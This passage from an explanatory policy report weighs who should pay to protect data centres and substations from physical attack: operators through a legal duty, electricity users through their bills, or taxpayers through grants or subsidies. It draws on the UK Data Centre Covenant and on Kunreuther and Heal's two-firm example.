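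The simplest option is to require operators by law to pay for protection. They profit from the site, know it best and can choose the cheapest way to meet a standard. For a $10 billion campus, the missing $4.65 million is less than 0.05 per cent of the investment. The same duty might force a small data centre to close, which is an argument for exempting sites below a threshold.

Operators would pass some of the cost on to customers, which seems fair because customers who need uninterrupted service benefit most from protection and can pay extra for a second site. A duty on every operator also stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Customers cannot easily reward good security themselves, because operators rarely disclose intrusions and buyers cannot tell how quickly guards would arrive.

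**Electricity users** could pay for protecting substations through their bills. If a utility spent $15 million on security and spread it over a million customers, each would pay $15. That is reasonable for a substation whose loss could black out the region, but much less so for one that mainly serves a single data centre campus. In its Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October 2026, the British government asks data centres to pay a fair share of energy costs, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

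In return, the Covenant also offers help to reach the front of the queue for a grid connection. A data centre can get this help if the government judges it "strategic", a term the government has yet to define, and if it passes five tests, including one on security. This costs taxpayers little directly, but other customers may wait longer. The security test covers secure computing for public services, sharing information with the government and high cyber standards. The Legal 500's summary of the test does not mention guards or spare equipment.

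The case for having taxpayers pay is strongest for area protection, which no operator could reasonably provide alone. Taxpayers also include people who would suffer from an outage but aren't customers of any operator. The American Security Project wants $2 billion of extra defences by 2030, which would cost about $6 per American.

Spending public money on a single company's fence is harder to justify. Bier warns that companies may lobby for protection they would not think worth buying themselves, and that guarding a famous building may benefit only its owner if attackers choose another target. A grant makes more sense when attackers want to hit only a few particular sites and have no good substitutes.

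A subsidy can persuade an owner to protect a site as well as a fine can, but different people pay. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, a payment of just over 5 to each firm would secure protection at both, and taxpayers would actually have to pay it. If courts instead made a firm pay for damage that spreads to its neighbour, the firm would be willing to spend up to 300 on protection rather than 200. But the neighbour would have to prove where the damage began, which can be slow. Investigators of the Pan Am bombing needed many months of forensic work to trace a single bag.
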